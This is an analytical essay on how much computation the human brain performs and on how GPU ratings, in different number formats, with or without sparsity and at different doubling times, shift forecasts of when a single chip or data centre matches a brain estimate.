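The dispute between Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and AI hardware, is largely about these zeros. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) covers the hardware needed to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top consumer GPU at the time, would be enough after programmers had spent a few years refining the software.

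Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second and lowers the upper end to 10¹⁴. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, partly because the higher number comes from treating all neurons like the large cortical cells that have thousands of synapses each. He also prefers a firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second to 1. He allows one FLOP per event, citing a model in which a neuron's branches do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs. The result is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he calls "a very conservative upper bound".

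Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ events per second but objects that they are "highly sparse ops". His arithmetic for running the same network on dense matrix hardware has two steps:

- Cortex has at least ten possible local connections for each real one, so 10¹⁴ synapses need a matrix with 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero.
- The hardware goes through the whole matrix 100 times per second, which takes 10¹⁷ operations per second.

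The thousandfold increase over Byrnes's figure is a factor of 10 for missing connections times a factor of 100 for silent ones. Cannell adds that the cerebellum would take even more compute because its connections are sparser.

The 10¹⁷ estimate is fair if the computation must run on matrix units, but not for GPUs in general. Byrnes compares his 10¹⁴ with the 4090's vector rating of 8.3 × 10¹³, and vector units don't require a dense matrix. Software can also store only the connections that exist and follow them when a neuron fires. Golosio and colleagues sort connections by the neuron they come from, so when a neuron fires, the program can go straight to the block of memory that holds its connections.

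In reply to the reader with the 17 H100s, Byrnes argued that software needn't copy the brain's wiring. The brain may represent an idea by a scattered set of active neurons, he wrote, but a program could give the idea a serial number. A column of about 100 neurons might likewise become a single unit in the code. In the post itself, he points out that a laptop can multiply numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it does the multiplication.

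If this is right, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ are both estimates of the compute needed to copy the brain's network, and a program that does the same job differently might need much less. The argument is sound, but nobody has written such a program, so the size of the reduction is a guess. Byrnes suggests a factor of perhaps 100 and says he is giving no justification for it.

### One byte per operation

Cannell's second objection is about memory bandwidth, and it also applies to Byrnes's vector rating. A single brain has only one set of spikes at each moment, so the chip uses each weight only once after reading it, as it does when a language model writes for a single user. Cannell allows one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The 4090 reads about 10¹² bytes per second, so he concludes that it would take 100 of them.

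Rubin reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so by the same rule it would take about five Rubins to run one brain. The sparse rating suggested that one Rubin could run 500. The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,600, and the bandwidth figure is much the better guide to a program that copies the brain's synapses. Several other assumptions about memory are possible:

| Assumption | Bytes read per second | Rubins per brain |
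|---|---|---|
| Memory never limits speed (sparse FP4 rating) | – | 0.002 |
| 100 gigabytes of compressed knowledge, read ten times per second | 10¹² | 0.05 |
| One byte per synaptic event | 10¹⁴ | 5 |
| 17 bytes per synaptic event | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 90 |
| Cannell's dense matrix, one byte per entry, read 100 times per second | 10¹⁷ | about 5,200 |

One byte is enough to store a synapse's weight, but a program that follows spikes must also look up which neuron each connection leads to and how long the signal takes to arrive. In their most tightly packed test, Golosio and colleagues fitted 3.8 billion synapses onto a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, or at most 17 bytes per synapse. Some of that memory holds other things, so 17 bytes is a high estimate of the data read per event, but it doesn't include the data written as results.

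The dense matrix does worst because the chip has to read all the zeros too. If the chip ran several hundred identical brains at once, it could use each weight it read for all of them, as it does when a language model serves many users. But if the copies learned separately, their weights would soon differ and could no longer be shared.

Memory capacity is also a constraint, and may be reached before the bandwidth limit. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes. Each of five GPUs would need to hold 20 terabytes, 250 times the memory of an H100.

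Byrnes avoids both constraints by denying that a program must store 10¹⁴ separate numbers. He reasons that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would compress to 100 gigabytes and contains 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person has. By those guesses, a tenth of the cortex would need about 1 gigabyte and the whole cortex about 10. A 4090 could read 10 gigabytes 100 times per second.

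In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The 4090 could still read all 100 gigabytes ten times per second, and Byrnes doubts that a thought requires searching everything one knows.

Cannell replies that compression saves memory but requires more computation. His example is a program that stores a three-dimensional scene in a neural network. The network is compact, but the program has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point, whereas it could look up that point quickly in a larger, sparser data structure. He thinks the brain is the larger, sparser kind of structure.

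Byrnes tests this by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He argues that if the brain's bulky storage saved computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A tenth of the cortex, working for 0.3 seconds at a whole-brain rate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP, so on these estimates GPT-3 does ten times better per FLOP.

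His figure for GPT-3 looks too low. At the usual six operations per weight, a pass through its 175 billion weights takes about 10¹² FLOP, which cuts the advantage to about a factor of three. Cannell uses 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and thinks the two are equal within the uncertainty. The test can't settle much in any case, because equating one such pass with 0.3 seconds of human thought is itself a guess.

### How fast GPUs run spiking networks

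Measured simulations are much slower than even Cannell's bandwidth rule predicts. The fastest single-GPU result in the review by Senk and colleagues is from 2023, when an RTX 4090 ran the cortical patch in 0.272 times real time. Ten simulated seconds therefore took 2.72 seconds:

9.6 billion events ÷ 2.72 seconds ≈ 3.5 billion events per second

At one byte per event, the 4090's bandwidth would allow about 10¹² events per second, roughly 280 times as many.

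The patch's small size probably explains part of the shortfall. Each 0.1-millisecond step contains only about 96,000 events, or 27 microseconds' worth of work for the GPU, which has to finish them before it starts the next step. A bigger network would give it more to do per step. The events are also awkward for a GPU because each spike requires it to access thousands of neurons scattered around its memory.

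Larger networks are also limited by communication, because the GPUs must keep exchanging data about which neurons have fired. Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque model on 32 V100s, and it took about 15 seconds to simulate one second. If every neuron fired ten times per second, the highest rate they give for cortical neurons, each V100 would have handled about 500 million events per second, a seventh of the 4090's rate on its small patch. The V100 is an older chip, but Golosio and colleagues got similar speeds from 32 A100s and name communication between machines as the limit.

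The same experiment tests whether a peak rating can be compared with an event count. The 32 V100s ran one copy of the macaque model at a fifteenth of real-time speed. Their combined 16-bit matrix rating is 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the model has 2.4 × 10¹¹ synaptic events per second at ten spikes per second. Dividing the rating by the event count gives a prediction of more than 16,000 copies in real time.

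Golosio and colleagues also built a much larger network, with 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 A100s. Its connections are random, so it is a test of the software more than a model of a brain. They expect the same method to fit 10¹⁴ synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. Storage alone for that many synapses would take about 40,000 A100s, at the 2.53 billion synapses per GPU used here.

Programmers can save memory by regenerating connections from random numbers as needed. Senk and colleagues note that the cortical patch keeps the same firing statistics even if one average value replaces all the weights in each population of neurons. Neither shortcut would work for a brain that has learned something, because its knowledge is in the particular connections and weights. Updating synapses during learning would add more computation, so the measured speeds may overstate how fast GPUs could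 simulate learning in a brain.

At the 4090's measured speed, processing 10¹⁴ events per second would take about 28,000 of these GPUs. If speed rose in proportion to memory bandwidth, the same rate would take about 1,500 Rubins. Both figures assume that communication between GPUs causes no slowdown. The macaque result contradicts this, though better software could recover some of the lost speed.

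Byrnes could fairly object that these programs simulate neurons in more detail than an AI would need. He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. One programmer's faithful imitation of it struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher versions had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs. But even if Byrnes's factor of 100 is right, it only reduces 28,000 GPUs to 280. Getting down to one also requires his claim that the brain's useful knowledge fits into 100 gigabytes, or some other large saving.

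## How far do the conventions move the date of brain-equivalent hardware?

The date when a GPU first matches a chosen brain estimate can move by about 24 years, depending on which of Rubin's ratings one uses. Counting sparsity moves the date by at most 2.3 years, and the number format and the switch to matrix units account for the rest.

### From a ratio to a number of years

Chip ratings have grown roughly exponentially, so a ratio between two ratings translates into a number of years:

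shift in years = doubling time × log₂(higher rating ÷ lower rating)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two ratings is the number of doublings between them, so a factor of eight is three doublings. If ratings double every 2.3 years, the lower one needs 6.9 years to reach the present level of the higher one.

The 2.3 years comes from Epoch AI, which fitted a trend to the FP32 ratings of 45 AI chips and gives a 90% range of 2.1 to 2.6 years. In Epoch AI's newer data, 16-bit ratings double at the same pace. This is what some common choices are worth:

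| Choice | Ratio | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin's FP4 rating with sparsity instead of without | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| H100's BF16 rating with sparsity instead of without | 2 | 2.3 |
| Counting a multiply-add as two operations instead of one | 2 | 2.3 |
| Peak rating instead of a sustained rate of 25% | 4 | 4.6 |
| H100 in dense BF16 instead of FP32 | 15 | 8.9 |
| H100 in sparse FP8 instead of FP32 | 59 | 13.5 |
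| Rubin in sparse FP4 instead of FP64 | 1,515 | 24 |

Epoch AI finds that, compared with FP32, chips are on average about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in INT4. In a similar calculation, it equates these speedups with 3 to 9 years of progress. The formula gives 5.3 to 9.6 years for the same speedups, so the lower end of Epoch AI's range looks too low.

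The formula gives an average, but chips arrive in generations about two years apart. The H100's peak in dense BF16 is 1% short of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That shortfall equals a delay of about two weeks under the formula, but NVIDIA's next generation came two years later.

The formula also assumes that the ratio between the two ratings stays the same, but the gap between NVIDIA's formats has widened. In 2020, when Carlsmith published his estimate, the A100's highest dense floating-point rating was 32 times its lowest, enough to move the date by 11.5 years. Rubin's highest is 1,060 times its lowest, which moves the date by 23 years. A forecast that doesn't specify a format is therefore ambiguous by twice as many years now as it would have been in 2020.

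### Doubling times by format

The doubling time is also a choice, and published figures run from 0.8 to 3.8 years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the growth of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Their figures are mostly much higher than Epoch AI's:

| Ratings counted | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
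|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, GPUs with few FP64 circuits | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 20% | 3.8 |
| FP32 on vector units | Epoch AI | 35% | 2.3 |
| 16-bit | Epoch AI | 36% | 2.3 |
| FP64, GPUs with many FP64 circuits | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 40% | 2.1 |
| FP32, then TF32 once available | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 51% | 1.7 |
| 16-bit, dense | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 1.4 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity where available | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 73% | 1.3 |
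| Each chip's highest rating in any format | Del Sozzo and colleagues, on "Huang's law" | 138% | 0.8 |

Much of the disagreement comes from matrix units. Epoch AI tracks them separately from vector units, while Del Sozzo and colleagues take whichever unit is faster on each chip. Their 16-bit trend therefore includes the jump to matrix units in 2017. It also changes format, because they use the FP32 rating for chips before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits. In their FP32 trend, they count TF32 as FP32 from 2020 on.

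They argue that vector and matrix units should be considered together because they compete for the same silicon. This fairly describes what a buyer who could use matrix units has gained, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation because chips can switch from vector to matrix units only once.

Sparsity has the same effect on a smaller scale. Only chips from 2020 onwards support it, so counting it raises the end of the trend line but not the beginning. Over the next ten years, 16-bit ratings would grow 127-fold at the doubling time without sparsity (1.43 years) and 234-fold at the doubling time with it (1.27 years). The higher forecast in effect assumes that NVIDIA will introduce something like 2:4 sparsity again.

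Following one format on one kind of unit avoids these jumps. From the V100 in 2017 to Rubin in 2026, NVIDIA's 16-bit matrix rating rose 32-fold, or five doublings at 1.8 years each. One of the five came from putting two dies in a package. Over the same period, the vector ratings doubled every 3.0 years in FP32 and every 4.3 years in FP64. A doubling time of 2.3 years may therefore be somewhat too long for matrix arithmetic. At 1.8 years per doubling, counting sparsity on an H100 shifts the date by 1.8 years, and Rubin's full spread of ratings shifts it by 19 years.

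Individual GPUs have also come to cost more and draw more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices doubled about every five years, before adjusting for inflation, and that the power limit of the best chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Dense 16-bit ratings doubled every 2.0 years per dollar, compared with every 1.4 years per GPU.

The format matters at least as much when forecasters use prices. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates that the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold in 17 years in single precision (FP32), 10 in half precision (FP16) and 5 in "half-precision fused multiply-add", which most likely means matrix units. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take 34, 20 or 10 years. AI Impacts' older *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which considers only single precision, estimates 10 to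 16 years for a tenfold fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* expresses little confidence in earlier estimates of this kind because they vary so much and use small datasets. Still, prices would be expected to fall fastest for the newer formats and units because they had just been introduced.

### Crossing dates for a single GPU

The table shows when one NVIDIA GPU first reached, or would reach, three estimates of the brain's computing power. 10¹⁵ is Carlsmith's central figure, 10¹⁷ is the top of his main range, and 10¹⁴ is Byrnes's upper bound. Dates after 2026 are extrapolated from Rubin's ratings, assuming a doubling every 2.3 years.

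| Rating | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, native | not yet | no trend | no trend |
| FP32, vector | 2025 (RTX 5090) | about 2033 | about 2048 |
| BF16, dense | 2017 (V100, in FP16) | 2024 (B200; the H100 was 1% short in 2022) | about 2037 |
| 8-bit, dense | 2018 (Quadro RTX 8000) | 2022 (H100) | about 2032 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 2018 (Quadro RTX 8000) | 2020 (A100) | about 2029 |
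| FP4, sparse | 2024 (B200) | 2024 (B200) | about 2028 |

The two early 8-bit ratings come from slides for an NVIDIA talk hosted by ACM. They are 261 trillion operations per second without sparsity for the Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation card, and 1,248 trillion with sparsity for the A100. The RTX 5090, the gaming card that succeeded the 4090, has an FP32 rating of about 105 trillion. The 2029 date assumes that sparsity would double Rubin's FP8 rating, although NVIDIA lists no such rating. No NVIDIA GPU had FP4 before 2024, so the first one to have it passed both 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second at launch.

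At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the dates run from 2020 to 2033, depending on the convention. The A100's ratings alone imply a similar gap. Its sparse 8-bit rating is 64 times its FP32 rating, a difference of six doublings. At 2.3 years per doubling, FP32 ratings would reach 10¹⁵ in early 2034.

A reader can easily lose nine of those years by mistaking TF32 for FP32. The B200's TF32 rating is 1,125 trillion operations per second, so the mistake makes it look as if a GPU passed 10¹⁵ in "32-bit" arithmetic in 2024.

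The later dates are much less certain than the earlier ones. Under Epoch AI's 90% range for the doubling time, FP32 ratings reach 10¹⁵ between 2032 and 2034, and 10¹⁷ between 2046 and 2051. If NVIDIA's FP32 ratings keep growing at their pace since 2017, they reach those levels in 2035 and 2054. For dense BF16, growth at the pace since 2017 means ratings reach 10¹⁷ in 2034 rather than 2037. All these dates assume continued exponential growth, which may not last another 20 years.

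FP64 shows how such an extrapolation can fail. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP64 ratings of NVIDIA's best GPUs grew by 41% a year. In 2022 the H100 reached 67 trillion operations per second on its matrix units, and at that growth rate a GPU should have passed 10¹⁴ in 2023. But NVIDIA moved the silicon to other formats, and that rating fell. The vector rating shows no growth to project either, at 34 trillion on the H100, 40 trillion on the rack version of Blackwell and 33 trillion on Rubin. No physical limit forced this change, and NVIDIA could do the same to FP32.

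Including chips from companies other than NVIDIA would change some of the dates. Epoch AI lists the BR100, a 2022 GPU from the Chinese company Biren, at 260 trillion operations per second in FP32 and about 1,000 trillion in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. With it included, FP32 would reach 10¹⁴ three years earlier and BF16 would reach 10¹⁵ two years earlier. In FP64, AMD's MI430X exceeds 10¹⁴, which no NVIDIA chip has reached without emulation.

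A crossing date for one GPU also depends partly on the assumed budget. A thousand GPUs have the combined rating that one GPU will reach after ten more doublings, so buying a thousand makes the date 23 years earlier. That is almost as large as the shift between Rubin's lowest and highest ratings.

### A line that changes format as it rises

NVIDIA's best-known chart of its own progress, which chief scientist Bill Dally has presented in several versions, uses different number formats for different chips. *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) includes a version that shows a thousandfold gain in ten years. The vertical axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS", or trillions of 8-bit integer operations per second, but the line starts with the FP32 rating of the K20X, a GPU from 2012, at 3.94 trillion. It continues through FP16 on vector units, FP16 on matrix units, INT8, and INT8 with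 sparsity, and ends with the H100's sparse FP8 rating of 4,000 trillion.

An earlier version, in the ACM slides, stops at the A100 and shows a 317-fold gain in eight years. A later version, in Dally (2024), *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, adds the B200 at 20,000 trillion operations per second in sparse FP4, which makes the gain 5,000-fold in 12 years.

Dally divides the gains into separate causes, which multiply together:

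| Cause | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions, mainly matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The line as drawn doubles about once a year. Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, the increase is 31-fold in ten years or 75-fold in twelve, a doubling about every two years in both cases. Formats and sparsity therefore supplied half the doublings. Matrix instructions were another one-off change. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes only a factor of 2.5 to smaller transistors, which drove most of the progress in earlier decades.

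One can also divide the thousandfold gain using only the published ratings:

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| FP32 on vector units, K20X to H100 | 17 |
| Matrix units instead of vector units | 7.4 |
| 8 bits instead of 32 | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Product | about 1,000 |

The split by ratings attributes a factor of 4 to the number format, instead of Dally's 16. His figure is what one would expect from the size of the multiplier circuits. He may be crediting the format with all the silicon it saves, including what NVIDIA then used for other circuits. The split by ratings is more useful to a forecaster because it shows that someone who never changed format gained a factor of 17 in ten years. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, almost exactly Epoch AI's trend.

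"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is the same kind of line turned into a forecast. It has steepened as formats have narrowed. Epoch AI cites a 2020 version of 25-fold every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. At the Computex trade fair in 2024, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, NVIDIA presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. That gain was from 19 trillion operations per second in FP16 on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion in sparse FP4 on the B200. Two of the ten doublings came from going from 16 bits to 4, and one from sparsity.

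Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 GPU, is already below both trend lines. Extending Dally's line from the B200 would put it at about 80,000 trillion operations per second, and Huang's law would put it above 100,000 trillion, or 10¹⁷, but NVIDIA rates it at 50,000 trillion. The B200's narrowest floating-point format was already FP4, so Rubin couldn't gain another factor of two by halving the width again.

Narrower number formats can't raise ratings much further. Going from 32 bits to 1 takes five halvings, and NVIDIA has already made three. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that widths can keep shrinking, but Dally expects roughly another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Even if all of that gain went into higher ratings, it would sustain yearly doubling for only a little over three years.

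Dally's chart still describes a real gain, because a company that moved its networks to each new number format as it arrived could do far more inference per chip. But the chart becomes misleading when someone draws a horizontal line across it for the brain to estimate when chips will match it. If the brain's computation needs 8 bits, the gains from NVIDIA's move to 4-bit formats don't bring that date any closer.

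### The ratings behind published comparisons

For scale, Carlsmith cites a V100, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for about $1 billion. The V100 figure matches its 16-bit matrix peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, while the Fugaku figure matches its sustained FP64 performance on the TOP500's test. The wording of Carlsmith's shorter summary hints at part of this difference, since it qualifies the V100's figure with "up to" but not Fugaku's.

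On these numbers, the V100 offers 25 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as Fugaku. With the V100's FP64 peak of 7.8 trillion FLOP/s, the advantage is only about twofold, and Fugaku's price includes the cost of developing its technology. The mismatch in precision doesn't affect Carlsmith's main point, that existing computers covered the range he found most plausible, because Fugaku exceeds 10¹⁷ FLOP/s even in FP64. It does affect estimates of the price of brain-equivalent hardware based on the V100, because reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 8 V100s at the 16-bit matrix rating and 64 at the FP32 rating.

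In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes chose a low rating for the RTX 4090, its FP32 vector rating of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Epoch AI lists the same card at 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Byrnes also quotes Cannell's figure of 10¹⁵ "low precision" operations per second for GPUs of about 2022, which is 12 times the rating he uses for his own comparison.

Another LessWrong post gives the 4090 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, four times its 16-bit matrix rating, almost certainly because the rating was doubled once for 8-bit numbers and again for sparsity. The two posts' figures for the same card differ 16-fold, and under the formula, that is a nine-year difference in the date. The second post also lists the fastest supercomputer of the time at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, which is El Capitan's sustained FP64 score. El Capitan scores nearly ten times as high on the low-precision test,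 so a reader who compares the post's two figures could wrongly conclude that it equals 1,300 gaming cards.

Several comparisons with the H100 use its sparse 8-bit rating without saying so. The reader of Byrnes's post who needed 17 H100s to match a brain would have needed 34 with the dense rating. In a comment on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, joshjob42 suggests that a model with 100 trillion weights, about as many as the brain has synapses, might rival the best humans. At two operations per weight and 15 tokens per second, it would need 3,000 trillion operations per second. The comment sets this beside an H100 at about 4,000 trillion in FP8, so one chip seems to be enough. At the dense rating it takes one and a half. (Storing the weights in 8 bits would take 1,250 H100s, so the arithmetic is hardly the main obstacle.)

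Forecasters sometimes use the H100 as a unit. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post, estimates that emulating one human brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 "H100-equivalents", and reports that experts expect such emulations in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Converting that unit to a newer chip requires a choice of format:

| Rating used for the conversion | Rubins equal to 10,000 H100s |
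|---|---|
| FP64, vector | 10,300 |
| FP32, vector | 5,200 |
| BF16, dense | 2,500 |
| FP8, dense | 1,100 |

Four years of progress have cut the number of chips needed by a factor of nine in FP8, but have not changed it in FP64. The wider formats could matter most for brain emulation, since neurons' slow variables tend to need about 32 bits.

The largest recent figure comes from NVIDIA. Its NVIDIA product page for Rubin, as of 2026, describes a 100-megawatt "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a rating of 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A footnote identifies this as a sparse FP4 figure. NVIDIA doesn't compare the site with a brain, but anyone who did could get very different answers:

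| Rating of the 40,000 GPUs | FLOP/s | Brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 2 × 10²¹ | 2,000,000 |
| FP4, dense | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,400,000 |
| FP8, dense | 7 × 10²⁰ | 700,000 |
| BF16, dense | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 160,000 |
| FP32, vector | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5,200 |
| FP64, vector | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1,300 |

The site's ratings are also close to another of Carlsmith's figures, 10²¹ FLOP/s. He thinks it less than 10% likely that the brain's tasks require more than that. The site's FP4 ratings are above this figure and its FP8 rating is below it, so whether a single data centre has passed even the pessimistic estimate for a brain depends on the format.

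### Compared with the uncertainty about the brain

Brain estimates differ by more than chip ratings do. Carlsmith's main range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans 13 doublings, or 31 years. The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation for brain emulation at several levels of detail. For the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible, AI Impacts lists 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵, a span of 53 years. All the estimates in the AI Impacts survey, from 10¹² to 10²⁸, span 122 years.

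The 24-year shift for Rubin is therefore smaller than the uncertainty about the brain, but not by much if one accepts Carlsmith's range, which corresponds to 31 years. Sparsity moves the date by only 2.3 years, which could reasonably seem negligible by comparison.

Counting sparsity is still worth correcting for, because it always moves the date earlier and can be removed by reading a footnote, while the uncertainty about the brain could move the date either way and can't yet be removed. Small choices also compound. Someone who uses the H100's sparse FP8 rating for a task that needs BF16, when the chip will sustain a quarter of its dense peak, overstates the available speed 16-fold and gets a date nine years too early. Most of the comparisons above use the flattering rating, though Byrnes's does not.

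Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does is linked to uncertainty about the precision required. Low estimates usually assume a simple neuron model that can run at low precision, while high estimates often assume detailed equations that need more bits. If 10¹³ 8-bit operations per second are enough, NVIDIA's P100 passed that rate in 2016, even in FP32. If the brain takes 10¹⁷ FP32 operations per second, equivalent hardware won't arrive until about 2048.
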